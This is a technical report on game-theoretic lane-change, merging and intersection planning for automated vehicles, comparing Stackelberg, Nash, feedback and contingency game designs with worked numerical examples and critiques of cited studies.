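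Write $a_L$ for the car's acceleration, $\sigma$ for its lane choice (left, stay or right), and $R(a_L, \sigma)$ for the set of accelerations $a_F$ that are best responses for the other driver. The leader solves

$$(a_L^*, \sigma^*) = \arg\min_{a_L,\, \sigma} \; \max_{a_F \in R(a_L, \sigma)} J_L(a_L, \sigma, a_F).$$

The inner maximum is the weak, or pessimistic, rule for ties. Suppose that after the car stayed behind the bus, the other driver had a cost of 3 for either reply. The car would then assign staying a cost of 4, the worse of its two outcomes, and would change lanes for a cost of 3. The rule protects the car only from a driver who is exactly indifferent. If the driver's cost of slowing down were 3.1, that reply would drop out of the set $R$ and the car would ignore it.

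The bus example needs only four evaluations. In the full design, accelerations can take any value within limits, so Hang and colleagues search over them with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best of many trial solutions.

The game outputs a lane and an acceleration, which the motion planner takes as inputs. The planner represents the road as a potential field whose value rises steeply around other vehicles and at the road's edges. It uses MPC to look for a path that keeps this value low, stays close to the centre line of the lane and needs little steering.

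### Two followers in a fixed order

A driver in the middle lane of a three-lane road may have to consider drivers on both sides. Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, modelled this case as a three-player game. The driver considering a lane change chooses first, the nearer of the two following drivers second, and the farther one third. Each can go left, straight or right, which makes 27 combinations.

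The computer works backwards. For each of the nine pairs of choices by the first two drivers, it finds the third driver's best response. Then, for each of the leader's three options, it finds the second driver's best choice, given how the third will reply. Finally it picks the leader's best option. The second driver is thus a follower of the first and a leader of the third. In symbols,

$$a_1^* = \arg\max_{a_1} \; \min_{a_2 \in R_2(a_1)} \; \min_{a_3 \in R_3(a_1, a_2)} U_1(a_1, a_2, a_3).$$

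The two minima are meant to handle ties, as the maximum is in Hang and colleagues' formula, but they have no effect here because Yoo and Langari also fixed how each driver breaks a tie. A driver goes straight when that is as good as changing lanes, and a driver in the middle lane chooses the first lane over the third when both are equally good.

They measured payoffs in metres. Staying in a lane is worth the clear distance ahead, up to the limit of what the driver can see. Moving to another lane is worth the clear distance there plus

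$$d - vT - D,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the competing car, $v$ its closing speed, $T$ how far ahead in time the driver looks, and $D$ the room that the lane change takes up. An aggressiveness index between 0 and 1 sets $T$, and more aggressive drivers look less far ahead. Yoo and Langari used the same index for inattentive drivers, arguing that the two often behave alike.

Suppose a driver has 50 metres clear ahead in their own lane and 60 metres in the next lane. A car 30 metres back in the next lane is closing at 8 m/s, and the lane change takes up 10 metres. Staying has a value of 50. An aggressive driver who looks one second ahead values changing lanes at 60 + (30 − 8 − 10) = 72, and so changes. A cautious driver who looks four seconds ahead values it at 60 + (30 − 32 − 10) = 48, and so stays.

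In the first simulations, one car drove in the middle lane while another, travelling 30% faster, approached in the third lane from 50 metres behind. When both drivers were normal, the slower car moved into the third lane and the faster one then moved into the middle lane. Two aggressive drivers made the same lane changes sooner, and the calculated risk of collision rose sharply. When the driver of the faster car was cautious and the other was aggressive, the cautious driver kept a safe distance. When both were cautious, neither changed lanes.

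Yoo and Langari then simulated traffic on a 200-metre stretch of highway. Attentive drivers had one crash and 12 near crashes, and inattentive drivers had two crashes and 26 near crashes. Yoo and Langari compared these results with the 100-Car study, in which the US road safety agency NHTSA recorded 82 crashes and 761 near crashes over two million miles of ordinary driving. The model produced about 13 near crashes for every crash, against about nine in the study. They claimed only a qualitative match, and the comparison is weak support for the model because the simulation had only three crashes and they chose the threshold for a near crash.

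In this model the drivers don't share their payoffs. Each solves a separate game, so the others may not reply as the leader computes. Yoo and Langari defended this as realistic but conceded that it complicates the notion of equilibrium.

The driving part of their design was minimal. It generated a smooth path and followed it with separate feedback controllers for speed and steering. They wrote that a real automated car would need an effective trajectory optimiser beneath the game, such as a robust form of MPC.

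### Driving styles and the 2020 tests

Hang and colleagues described a driving style by how much weight a driver puts on each part of the cost.

| Style | Safety | Comfort | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Normal | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Cautious | 70% | 20% | 10% |

They took these weights from earlier research. Their analysis of the NGSIM highway recordings found that aggressive drivers drove faster, accelerated harder and followed more closely, which fits the direction of the weights but does not establish their values. The weights describe the other driver in the integrated framework and the automated car itself in the human-like design, where a passenger late for a flight could choose a different style from a passenger with small children. The motion planner also uses driving style. It extends the potential field around an aggressive driver's car further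 along the direction of travel, and so keeps a greater distance.

Hang and colleagues tested the integrated framework in simulation. In the simplest case, the automated car drove at 20 m/s, 50 metres behind a car doing 15 m/s. Another driver was doing 12 m/s in the left lane, two metres behind the automated car. An aggressive driver sped up to close the gap, and the automated car stayed in its lane and had to slow down after 6 seconds. With a normal driver, the automated car changed lanes, and with a cautious one it did so earlier. In a three-lane version, the car moved right when the driver on the left was aggressive and the one on the right was normal. When both were normal, it moved left, where its cost function was lower. The framework has no step for inferring a driver's style, so these runs don't show what the car would do with the wrong weights for a driver.

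The human-like design allowed a direct comparison of leading with simultaneous choice. In one scenario the car's lane was ending. It was travelling at 20 m/s, with another car two metres behind it in the next lane at 15 m/s. With normal weights, the car merged after 5.04 seconds under a Nash equilibrium and after 5.36 seconds as Stackelberg leader, with slightly more room. Leading cut its safety, comfort and progress costs by 22%, 20% and 22%. In an overtaking scenario on a curved three-lane road, leading cut them by 31%, 26% and 27%. (Hang and colleagues put the comfort figure at 34%, but their own values, 191 and 142, give 26%.)

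These gains are less impressive than they look. In a one-shot game where the follower has only one best reply and behaves as modelled, a leader can never do worse than in a Nash equilibrium, because it can always choose its Nash action and receive the Nash reply. The game therefore favours the leader before any simulation is run. Hang and colleagues also tabulated costs only for the automated car, so the comparison leaves out the effect of its leadership on the other driver.

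The cautious setting showed a weakness of judging by cost alone. In the merging scenario, the cautious car let the other driver pass and merged behind. When it decided to move over, it was doing 17 m/s under the Nash equilibrium but only 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) as leader, while the car in front was doing 21.5 m/s. All three costs were still lower for the leader. However, its cost function does not include traffic approaching from behind in the new lane, and a driver there would find a car at 40 km/h on a highway alarming.

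More recent designs keep the same basic game. Shi, Zhai and Liu, in *Stackelberg Game Based on Trajectory Prediction for Lane Change in Mixed Traffic*, also make the automated car the leader and include driving styles in the human follower's payoffs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Game Theory-based Lane Change Decision Model for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested their Stackelberg model in more realistic situations. They took conflicts recorded in the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study and replaced the lane-changing car with one controlled by the model. The substituted car completed the lane changes and eased the conflicts somewhat compared with the original drivers.

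### A manoeuvre that the car cannot drive

The main objection to this separation is that the game chooses a manoeuvre without checking whether the planner can carry it out. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (Costa, Cerrito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a high-level decision to keep up a high speed, which can leave the planner with a path that is infeasible from the first moment. Hang and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2020. Designers usually turn the decision into limits for the planner, and if the limits are too narrow, the planner may find no solution.

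A game that correctly predicts that another driver will yield can still choose a merge that the car has no room to finish, if its table has a single "yields" column that covers both gentle and hard braking. Suppose a car on a ramp is travelling at 20 m/s, level with a car in the lane travelling at 25 m/s. The merging car can accelerate at 3 m/s² and needs to be 15 metres ahead before it moves over. It needs 146 metres of ramp if the other driver holds their speed, 112 metres if they brake at 1 m/s², and 93 metres if they brake at 2 m/s². With 100 metres left, it can merge ahead only in the last case.

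The two layers also run at different rates, which *CoMoCAVs* gives as typically once a second for decisions and 50 times a second for motion control. A decision is therefore effectively irrevocable once the car has begun to act on it. At 25 m/s, the car travels 25 metres between decisions. A slow decision layer gives a Stackelberg leader some of the commitment that the model requires, but it also holds the car to its choice when the other driver doesn't respond as predicted.

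Costa and colleagues conclude that a single optimisation should choose the manoeuvre and the trajectory together. Their planner uses a potential field that changes over the planning horizon and covers every position each surrounding vehicle could reach. This removes the mismatch between the layers, but there is no longer a game because the planner doesn't model how other vehicles respond to the car. Without communication between vehicles, the covered area also grows quickly. A vehicle that can brake or accelerate at 3 m/s² could be anywhere in a 48-metre range after four seconds, which brings back the freezing robot problem in dense traffic.

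Both of Hang and colleagues' 2020 designs keep the game and have the motion planner return its predicted positions and speeds to the decision layer for use in the next decision. However, the game still scores each manoeuvre with a formula before the planner has produced a trajectory for it. Other designs give the short-range planner a long-range estimate of value instead of a manoeuvre, and the planner chooses how to act on it.

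### Building the payoffs from trajectories

A more direct reply is to compute the trajectories first and play the game over them. Kataria and colleagues' intersection controller already did this crudely, by predicting where each vehicle would be if it held a candidate acceleration for the whole horizon. Zhang, Kulcsár and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Decision Making and Trajectory Planning*, did it for lane changes with properly planned paths. They sampled lane-change durations and distances covered along the road, and computed a smooth trajectory for each combination. These trajectories were the leader's options. The other driver could respond with one of several accelerations, and a utility function scored every pairing for both drivers.

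The equilibrium is again Stackelberg, with the automated car as leader, but every option in the table is now a path the planner has already computed. In the ramp example, the table would have separate columns for the driver braking at 1 m/s² and at 2 m/s². Merging ahead would be feasible only in the second column, and the automated car would do it only if braking at 2 m/s² was the driver's best response.

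Zhang and colleagues checked their solver against an open-source one and found it reliable. They then compared its lane changes with traffic scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and reported that the method imitated human behaviour well. Agreement with another solver shows that they computed the equilibrium correctly, but only the highD comparison is evidence of whether drivers behave that way. If the other driver acts irrationally, the car returns to its original lane. This is sensible when overtaking, but a car on a ramp that is about to end can't do it.

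*A Mandatory Lane Changing Integrated Decision Making and Planning Method* covers lane changes that the road requires. Its planner prepares only two trajectories, one that keeps the lane and one that changes it. A Stackelberg game with the following car, which takes account of its driver's style, selects one of them, and the planner then refines it.

The same construction works without a leader. In *Planning Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering in Work Zones Through Game-Theoretic Trajectory Generation*, Nour, Sarkar and Zaki (2026) sampled six-second trajectories for a car that had to leave a closed lane and for the nearest car behind it in the next lane. They solved the resulting payoff table for a Nash equilibrium, let both cars drive for two seconds and solved again. On a simulated stretch of the M50 motorway in Dublin with one lane closed, the method reduced conflicts by 35% compared with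 standard car-following and lane-changing models. Those models use neither a game nor sampled trajectories, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two caused the improvement.

Feasible trajectories don't guarantee sensible payoffs, either. Nour and colleagues scored each pair of trajectories out of 10, with half the weight on safety, 20% on progress and 30% on avoiding hard braking. A collision sets the safety score to zero but doesn't change the other two, so a pair of trajectories that ends in a crash can still score 5. A pair that leaves 40% of the desired gap, but makes little progress and brakes hard, scores little more than 2.

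*A Game-Theoretic Intention Planning Method for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from Jilin University, links the two layers more closely by defining an intention as a region of road, a range of speeds and some points to aim for, which a planner can use directly. A vehicle that crosses enters the shared area first, while one that yields leaves enough space for the other to do so. For each intention, an optimiser finds the best way to drive within the region, weighing accuracy, comfort, energy use and travel time. The payoff depends on how much worse the result is than driving with no one else around, and on the distance between the vehicles.

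This method represents driving style by social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two drivers' rewards, the first driver's payoff is

$$U_1 = r_1 \cos\varphi + r_2 \sin\varphi.$$

An angle $\varphi$ of 0 describes an egoist, 45° describes a prosocial driver who values both rewards equally, and −45° describes a competitive driver who gains from the other's losses. In the merge game from the start of this report, a competitive lane driver would value a crash at 0, because the two losses of 10 cancel out, and yielding to a merging car at about −1.4. That driver would hold their speed whatever the merging car did, so a merging car that led the game should wait. The Jilin method avoids this absurd ranking of a crash above yielding by treating collision avoidance as a constraint that no preference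 can override.

Neither car leads in this game. Each car uses the other's acceleration to estimate how likely that car is to yield, then computes the expected payoff of its own two options. It predicts both cars' choices with the noisily rational formula, moves its estimates part of the way towards the prediction and repeats the calculation. The Jilin paper doesn't name an equilibrium, but if the calculation settles, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each car's probabilities are a noisily rational response to the other's.

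In one simulated test, a car doing 100 km/h approached another that was 25 metres ahead, doing 80 km/h and trying to cut in. With the first car set to be prosocial and the second egoistic, both braked at first. After 0.8 seconds the egoistic car detected the other slowing and accelerated into the gap, and at 2.0 seconds the prosocial car sped up to follow. Swapping the styles reversed the order. When either car was competitive, it accelerated as hard as it could from the start and went first. Both cars ran the same method and had perfect information about each other's movements, so these tests show only that two copies of the method could settle which car goes first.

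Planning real trajectories also takes time. The Jilin method averaged 84 milliseconds per decision in the cut-in scenario and 65 at an intersection, roughly ten thousand times as long as Kataria and colleagues' game over fixed accelerations. Most of that time went to trajectory optimisation, and the time grows in proportion to the number of intentions considered. The method is fast enough for a layer that decides once a second, as long as the car is dealing with one other vehicle and a few intentions.

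## The view that a long-horizon strategic game should guide a short-horizon planner

Fisac and colleagues use a game to score situations rather than to choose a manoeuvre. Their upper layer uses a crude model of how the cars move over the next five seconds to compute how well each arrangement of the two cars is likely to turn out for the automated car. The lower layer plans the next half second with a detailed model of the vehicle, and adds to its reward the score of the situation in which that half second ends. It receives no command to merge, but steers towards situations ahead of the other driver if they score higher than situations behind.

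A planner can use a score more easily than a command, because a score lets it choose the next best situation when it cannot reach the best one.

### A driver who adjusts at every step

Fisac and colleagues' main objection to the undivided game is that the modeled human driver responds to the car's whole planned trajectory as if it were visible and fixed. If the car plans to cut in after three seconds, the modeled driver starts easing off at once. A real driver sees only a car speeding up in the next lane, perhaps to reach an exit, and has no reason to ease off yet, so the gap the plan relies on may not open.

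In the feedback game, the driver chooses an action every half second, given both cars' positions and speeds and the autonomous car's current action. The driver brakes when braking is the best choice in the present situation. The driver can also influence the autonomous car, for example by speeding up to close the gap, which may make dropping back the car's best choice. A driver who has accepted the car's whole plan can't do that, because the plan doesn't change with the driver's actions. The autonomous car still leads, since it moves first in each step, but it commits to each action for only half a second.

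Li, Sojoudi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The computation of approximate feedback Stackelberg equilibria* that a feedback strategy also remains optimal after a disturbance, such as an unexpected swerve, because it specifies an action for every state. Frequent replanning is not a full substitute. In their example, a leader that recomputes an open-loop Stackelberg plan at every step follows a quite different path from a feedback Stackelberg leader, even without disturbances.

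### Solving the game backwards

Here $s$ is the simplified state of the two cars, $a_A$ and $a_H$ are the actions of the automated car and the human, $r_A$ and $r_H$ are their rewards in one step, and $\phi(s, a_A, a_H)$ is the next state. The solver fills in two tables, $V_A(s,k)$ and $V_H(s,k)$, with the total reward each party can expect from step $k$ onwards.

1. Set both tables to zero for the time after the last step, $K$.
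2. Take the last step, one state $s$ and one action $a_A$. For each human action, compute the human's total reward, $q_H(a_H) = r_H(s, a_A, a_H) + V_H(\phi(s, a_A, a_H), k+1)$.
3. Turn these totals into probabilities, $P(a_H \mid a_A)$, with the noisily rational formula.
4. Average over the human's actions to find what $a_A$ is worth to the car, $q_A(a_A) = \sum_{a_H} P(a_H \mid a_A)\,[\,r_A(s, a_A, a_H) + V_A(\phi(s, a_A, a_H), k+1)\,]$, and average $q_H$ in the same way.
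5. Repeat this for every $a_A$, pick the one with the highest $q_A$, and store the two averages for that action as $V_A(s,k)$ and $V_H(s,k)$.
6. Do the same for every other state, then move back one step and start again from the second instruction.

The fourth instruction in Fisac and colleagues' published pseudocode seems to contain a slip. It evaluates the car's reward at one fixed human action inside the sum, which would make the probabilities irrelevant. The version above averages over the human's actions, as their reward equations do.

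A toy example shows how the recursion works. In the last step, the merging car is one car length ahead of the lane driver and needs to be two lengths ahead to merge safely. The car can gain a length by accelerating, and the driver can add one by braking. Either action lowers the payoff of whoever takes it by 1. A safe merge adds 6 to the car's payoff, and merging only one length ahead lowers both payoffs by 6.

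| | Driver brakes | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Car accelerates** | 5, −1 | 5, 0 |
| **Car holds speed** | 6, −1 | −6, −6 |

If the car accelerates, it gets 5 whatever the driver does. If it holds its speed, the driver gets −1 by braking and −6 by not braking, and so brakes with probability 0.993. Holding speed is therefore worth about 5.92 to the car, so the car chooses it and relies on the driver to make room. The solver stores 5.92 for the car and −1.03 for the driver. For the previous time step, it adds these values to the immediate rewards of every pair of actions that results in a lead of one length.

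Computation is proportional to the product of the numbers of states, car actions, human actions and time steps, or $O(|S| \cdot |A_A| \cdot |A_H| \cdot K)$. The states within one step don't depend on each other, so a machine with enough processors could update them all at once, and the time would grow only with $K$. The difficulty is the number of states, because describing two cars fully takes eight numbers, and a grid with 20 values of each would have 25.6 billion states.

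Fisac and colleagues therefore simplified the upper game. On a straight highway, they kept only the distance between the cars along the road, $x_{\text{rel}}$, the automated car's position across the road, $y_A$, and the difference in speed, $v_{\text{rel}}$. These change according to

$$\dot{x}_{\text{rel}} = v_{\text{rel}}, \qquad \dot{y}_A = w_A, \qquad \dot{v}_{\text{rel}} = a_A - a_H - \tilde{\alpha}\, v_{\text{rel}},$$

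where $w_A$ is the car's sideways speed, $a_A$ and $a_H$ are now the two accelerations, and $\tilde{\alpha}$ stands for friction. The model assumes that the human drives at about 30 m/s and that the car can reach any sideways speed up to 2.5 m/s within one step. The grid has 101 × 17 × 43 points, or 73,831 states.

This version assumes that the human stays in the left lane. A second version adds the human's lateral position and uses a grid of 75 × 12 × 12 × 21 points. That is 226,800 states, about three times as many as in the first version, even though Fisac and colleagues made the grid coarser in every other variable. Both versions cover 5 seconds in steps of 0.5 seconds.

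### Adding the value to the short-range plan

The car never carries out the actions that the upper game computes. It uses only the table of values. The lower planner works in steps of 0.1 seconds over 0.5 seconds, so $M = 5$, and maximises

$$V_A\big(g(x_M)\big) + \sum_{t=0}^{M} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the car's reward in step $t$, which depends on how both cars drive, $x_M$ is the detailed state in which the half second ends, and $g$ converts a detailed state into a simplified one. The planner looks up the first term and estimates its slope from neighbouring grid points. It therefore takes account of the next 5.5 seconds while optimising only half a second of driving.

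Planners for single vehicles use the same method. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes several that add an estimate of long-run value to a short plan to make it less short-sighted. Fisac and colleagues' estimate comes from a game, so it accounts for how the other driver is likely to react. The solver also computes this estimate for every state on the grid, so the estimate can guide the car towards a manoeuvre that a step-by-step search would miss.

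Within the half second, the planner alternates between improving the car's plan and predicting the human's best response to it, as Sun and colleagues' courteous car does. The planner leaves out the influence gradient, which measures how a small change in the car's plan would change the human's response, so the car is a Stackelberg leader only in the upper game.

### Merging and overtaking in simulation

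Fisac and colleagues tested the half-second planner on a simulated two-lane highway, alone and with each of the two value tables. Both drivers preferred the left lane. The automated car also had a slightly higher target speed than the human and earned reward for being ahead.

| Test | Half-second planner alone | With the table that keeps the human in the left lane | With the table that lets the human change lanes |
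|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy merge:** car starts ahead in the right lane | Merged slowly | Merged quickly | Merged quickly |
| **Hard merge:** car starts behind in the right lane | Overtook but stayed in the right lane | Overtook and merged in front | Overtook and merged in front |
| **Overtaking:** car starts behind in the same lane | Accelerated, then braked and stayed behind | Moved right, passed and moved back | Drove up behind the human, then passed on whichever side was free |

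In the overtaking test, the car with the simpler table reached 39.94 m/s, about 144 km/h and almost 5 m/s above its target speed. The car with the larger table first put pressure on the human from behind, because the game predicted the human would have an incentive to move over. If the human stayed in the lane, the car passed on the right.

Fisac and colleagues defined success as getting past the human and merging in front. By that measure the value tables helped, since the half-second planner failed two of the three tests. The measure doesn't penalize the car's tailgating or speeding.

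### Longer foresight or a better model of the driver

The value table lets the planner look further ahead, and it also replaces a driver who knows the car's plan with one who reacts at each step. To separate these effects, Fisac and colleagues extended the half-second planner's horizon to 2 seconds and started its search from three manoeuvres: steering fully left, fully right and straight ahead. The longer planner could no longer run in real time, and they couldn't extend its horizon further.

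This stronger planner also failed to overtake, with or without the influence gradient, although the simulated human in this test knew the car's plan, as the planner assumed. The car sped up because the planner predicted that the human would make room, but the human sped up too and stayed in front. In a second test, the human kept to 24 m/s. The car had to brake abruptly to avoid a collision and stayed behind, because at every step the planner predicted that the human would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second.

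Fisac and colleagues conclude that the assumption about what the human knows is at fault, and the second test supports them. The car braked hard because it was waiting for a reaction to a plan that the human couldn't see. The first test is weaker evidence. By their figure, a lane change takes about 1.5 seconds, so moving out, passing and moving back takes longer than the planner's 2-second horizon. A planner with that horizon may fail simply because the reward for finishing the pass falls outside it.

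They also put the influence gradient back into the half-second planner, underneath the value tables. In the hard merge, with either table, the car tried to move into the left lane before it had passed the human, and the two collided. In the overtaking test, the car with the simpler table became similarly aggressive. Elsewhere the gradient made no difference, and it takes a lot of computation, so they left it out. Even this short form of leadership, in which the simulated human could predict the car's path for the next half second, caused a crash when the human made less room than the car expected.

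The upper game has its own setting for how far the car relies on its model of the human. Fisac and colleagues call this setting the inverse temperature and multiply the human's expected payoff, $Q_H$, by it in the noisily rational formula. Higher values represent a more predictable human. The car overtook when the inverse temperature was 1 but stayed behind when it was below 0.3, because a less predictable human made a collision more likely.

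The toy example has a similar threshold, at about 0.48. When the parameter is 1, the car holds its speed and relies on the driver to brake. At 0.3, the driver brakes only 82% of the time, so holding speed is worth just 3.81 and the car accelerates to make its own room. If an engineer sets the parameter too high, the car will rely on other people to prevent its collisions.

### Real drivers, more vehicles and the size of the table

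The simulated human in all these tests was a trajectory optimiser much like the one inside the planner. The tests therefore check how the method performs when its model of the human is roughly right, but they provide little evidence of how people would react to being tailgated.

In *Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games*, Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues had a person use a keyboard to drive a simulated car and try to overtake a line of four automated trucks, which ideally kept 9-metre gaps to save fuel. The truck just behind the person's car played the game. When another car came towards the person in the overtaking lane, a truck with the game's value estimate braked early and opened a gap before the person moved over. A truck with only the half-second planner braked once the person was already merging, and in one run it almost hit the car. When an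 exit was approaching but there was no oncoming car, the truck with the value estimate closed its gap slightly to discourage the person from cutting in.

Stefansson and colleagues recorded the person's driving with the first controller and replayed it for the second, so the person couldn't react to what the second controller did. They report similar behaviour when they recorded with the second controller and replayed for the first. They also had to penalize the truck heavily for a crash between the person and the oncoming car. Without this penalty, a truck that correctly predicts the person's desperation might exploit it by closing the gap and blocking their escape.

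Adding vehicles is harder because a third car would add a distance, a position across the road and a speed to the state. On the larger grid, that would multiply the number of states by 18,900, to more than four billion. Fisac and colleagues limited their method to two vehicles for this reason. They also computed the tables in advance, and a car would need a separate table for each kind of road and encounter. Stefansson and colleagues needed one table for a car alongside the trucks and another for a car near a gap. The two tables had 367,000 states in total, and they trained neural networks to approximate both.

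Li and colleagues avoid the grid by solving the feedback Stackelberg game only near the path that the cars are likely to take. They approximate the game around a candidate trajectory, solve the approximation and repeat. Their method handles more than two players and constraints such as keeping a safe distance, and they tested it on a highway merge. However, it finds only a local equilibrium, so it loses the advantage of solving over the whole grid, which helps a planner find a route on the other side of a car.

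Another way is to include only a few of the surrounding road users as players. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, select them using a graph of who affects whom. In simulated intersections, this took much less computation than a game with everyone, and the car needlessly waited and yielded less often than when it played a separate game with each vehicle.

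### A router above a Nash game

Later designs also put a game in each layer or a decision-maker above a game, but they divide the decisions between layers differently. *A Convex Formulation of Game-theoretic Hierarchical Routing* (Lee, Donnel and colleagues, 2025) puts a leader with discrete choices above a Nash game over trajectories. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) puts a game about rules and long-term goals above a game about uncertain intentions.

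| Design | Upper layer | Lower layer | What passes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues | Feedback Stackelberg game, car leads | Half-second trajectory planning with alternating best responses | A value for each state |
| Lee and colleagues | One router chooses routes and anticipates the vehicles | Nash game over the vehicles' trajectories | A route for each vehicle |
| Schweppe and Schmuck | Turn-based game on a graph, won or lost | Generalised Nash game with several possible intentions | Goals and prohibitions |

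Lee and colleagues' router resembles an air traffic controller. It chooses which waypoints each aircraft visits and in what order, and it wants to minimise the total control effort, which stands for fuel. The aircraft then play a game in which each minimises its own cost, given the others' paths. With $z_u$ for the router's yes-or-no choices and $z_l^j$ for vehicle $j$'s trajectory, the router solves

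$$\min_{z_u,\, z_l} \; J_u(z_u, z_l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_l^j \in \arg\min_{\tilde{z}_l^j} \; J_l^j(z_u, \tilde{z}_l^j, z_l^{\neg j}) \;\; \text{for every vehicle } j,$$

where $z_l^{\neg j}$ stands for the other vehicles' trajectories. The router is a Stackelberg leader whose follower is a whole group, and its "best response" is the group's Nash equilibrium.

The followers' limits put sharp corners in the problem, as they do in Burger and colleagues' planner. Lee and colleagues remove the corners by leaving speed and acceleration limits out of the vehicles' game. The router then adjusts the trajectories until they respect the limits, and incurs a penalty for each adjustment. The remaining problem is easy to solve if the yes-or-no choices may take fractional values. An algorithm called branch and bound fixes these choices one at a time and discards every set of routes that can't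 beat the best one found so far.

In one test, a router picked three of seven waypoints for each of two vehicles. When the vehicles flew independently, the first went through points 5, 4 and 6 and the second through 7, 3 and 4. When each vehicle had the added goal of staying a fixed distance to one side of the other, the router switched the first to 5, 3 and 6 and the second to 7, 1 and 4. It changed the waypoints because it accounted for how the vehicles would fly.

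Lee and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the best routes overall. The proof covers the modified problem, in which vehicles ignore their own limits when they respond to one another, and it requires every cost and constraint to be convex. Collision avoidance isn't convex, because a car can pass another on either side, and the vehicles in the tests don't have to avoid each other. On a road, no router can assign other people's routes. A car could still use the same structure by treating its own choice between merging and waiting as the upper decision, but it would then need to solve the lower game with collision avoidance included.

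### Rules above a contingency game

Schweppe and Schmuck start from a different weakness of short-range planning. A car that only avoids collisions may never get into the right lane in time for its exit, and two warehouse robots may give way to each other forever. They write the car's or robot's task in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, such as "whenever someone asks you to enter a region, eventually enter it" or "never share this region with the other robot".

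A program turns the task into a game on a graph. Each node is a context, for example "I am in region 5, the other robot is in region 1, and I have a request to enter region 1". The robot and its surroundings take turns moving from node to node, and the robot wins if it satisfies the task whatever the others do within some stated assumptions. No leader anticipates a best response here, because the robot's strategy has to work against every permitted reply.

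The solution is a strategy template that lists moves the robot must never make, moves it may make only finitely often, and groups of moves from which it must keep choosing if the chance keeps recurring. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) proves that a template built this way wins. The robot can wait to see what the others do before it picks among the allowed moves.

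The lower layer makes that choice with a contingency game, a method that Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, introduced. Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian in the road who may keep walking or turn back. The car plans one trajectory for each possibility, weighted by how likely it is, and requires all of them to begin with the same actions until a branching time $t_b$, when it expects to know what the pedestrian wants:

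$$\min \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, J(\tau_\theta, \tau^H_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_{\theta,t} = u_{\theta',t} \;\; \text{for all } \theta, \theta' \text{ and } t < t_b.$$

Here $\theta$ is a possible intention, $b(\theta)$ its probability, $\tau_\theta$ and $\tau^H_\theta$ the car's and the pedestrian's trajectories under it, and $u_{\theta,t}$ the car's action at time $t$. For each possible intention, the car and the pedestrian play a generalised Nash game, in which neither leads and each one's constraints can depend on the other's trajectory. If $t_b$ is at the start of the horizon, the car has to commit to one intention. If it is at the end, one plan has to suit both, and the car slows sharply.

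In Schweppe and Schmuck's design, the current context determines which contingency game the robot plays. The other agents' available moves in the graph become their possible intentions, the template's preferred moves become the robot's goals, and its forbidden moves become constraints. Their solver took 0.039 seconds on average for a three-car merge planned over 30 steps, about a tenth of the time the next fastest solver took.

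One experiment, on a small wheeled robot replanning 20 times a second, compared the design with a version that had no contingency game. Another robot entered region 1 after 12 seconds. Without the contingency game, the first robot had already driven into region 1, so both robots were there at once, which the task prohibited. With the game, the first robot approached region 2 and reached region 1 sooner once the other had left. In a highway simulation, a fast car moved into the lane that the automated car wanted. An ordinary MPC planner with a short horizon merged in front of the fast car and made it brake, while the contingency planner with the same horizon stayed in its lane.

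The guarantee that the robot will complete its task assumes that other agents follow the rules written into the task, and drivers often don't. Below the graph, the solver replaces hard limits with penalties, and the planner applies a prohibition only when it considers the relevant context likely enough. Either could let the robot take an action that the upper layer forbids.

A single branching time is also too simple when there are several people nearby, because a close cyclist's intention may become clear well before a distant driver's. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins et al., 2026) allows a separate branching time for each person. In 100 randomised encounters between three agents, the success rate rose from 66% to 94%, and average planning time fell from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds. A car moving at 30 m/s would travel about 14 metres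 in 0.46 seconds, before its next plan was ready.

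## The view that leader and follower are intentions to be inferred

Most of the designs described so far fix in advance who leads. In Kataria and colleagues' controller, for example, an engineer sets the car's role with an input of 1 or 0. A group of engineers that began at the University of Michigan instead treats the roles as drivers' intentions. A leader is a driver who intends to go first, a follower is one who intends to yield, and the automated car has to infer which it has met.

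The idea comes from a traffic simulator described in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which was meant to provide realistic simulated drivers for testing automated cars. The paper focuses on intersections without lights or signs because drivers there have to decide among themselves who goes first. About half of fatal intersection crashes in the United States happen at intersections of this kind.

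### A follower who assumes the worst

A Stackelberg follower sees the leader's action $a$ before choosing the $b$ that maximises $U_F(a, b)$. Li and colleagues object that drivers react with a delay. A driver sees what another car did in one time step and can act on it only in the next, and a step in their model lasts a full second. A follower who can't see the leader's current action can't respond to it. They therefore give the follower a maximin strategy, which is the choice with the best worst-case outcome:

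$$b^* = \arg\max_{b} \; \min_{a} \; U_F(a, b).$$

The leader knows that the follower chooses this way and picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \; U_L(a, b^*).$$

In the merge game from the first section, a lane driver who plays follower yields, because the worst case is 0 for yielding and −10 for holding speed. The merging car, as leader, expects this and merges. The result is the same as in the Stackelberg game, but the lane driver would have yielded even if the merging car had waited.

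That difference changes the car's decision in Hang and colleagues' example of the car stuck behind a bus. As the Stackelberg leader, the car stays in its lane at a cost of 2, because the driver on the left would see this and speed up. A maximin driver slows down whatever the car does, because the worst-case cost is 6 for speeding up and 5 for slowing down. Staying would then cost the car 4 and changing lanes 3, so the car changes lanes.

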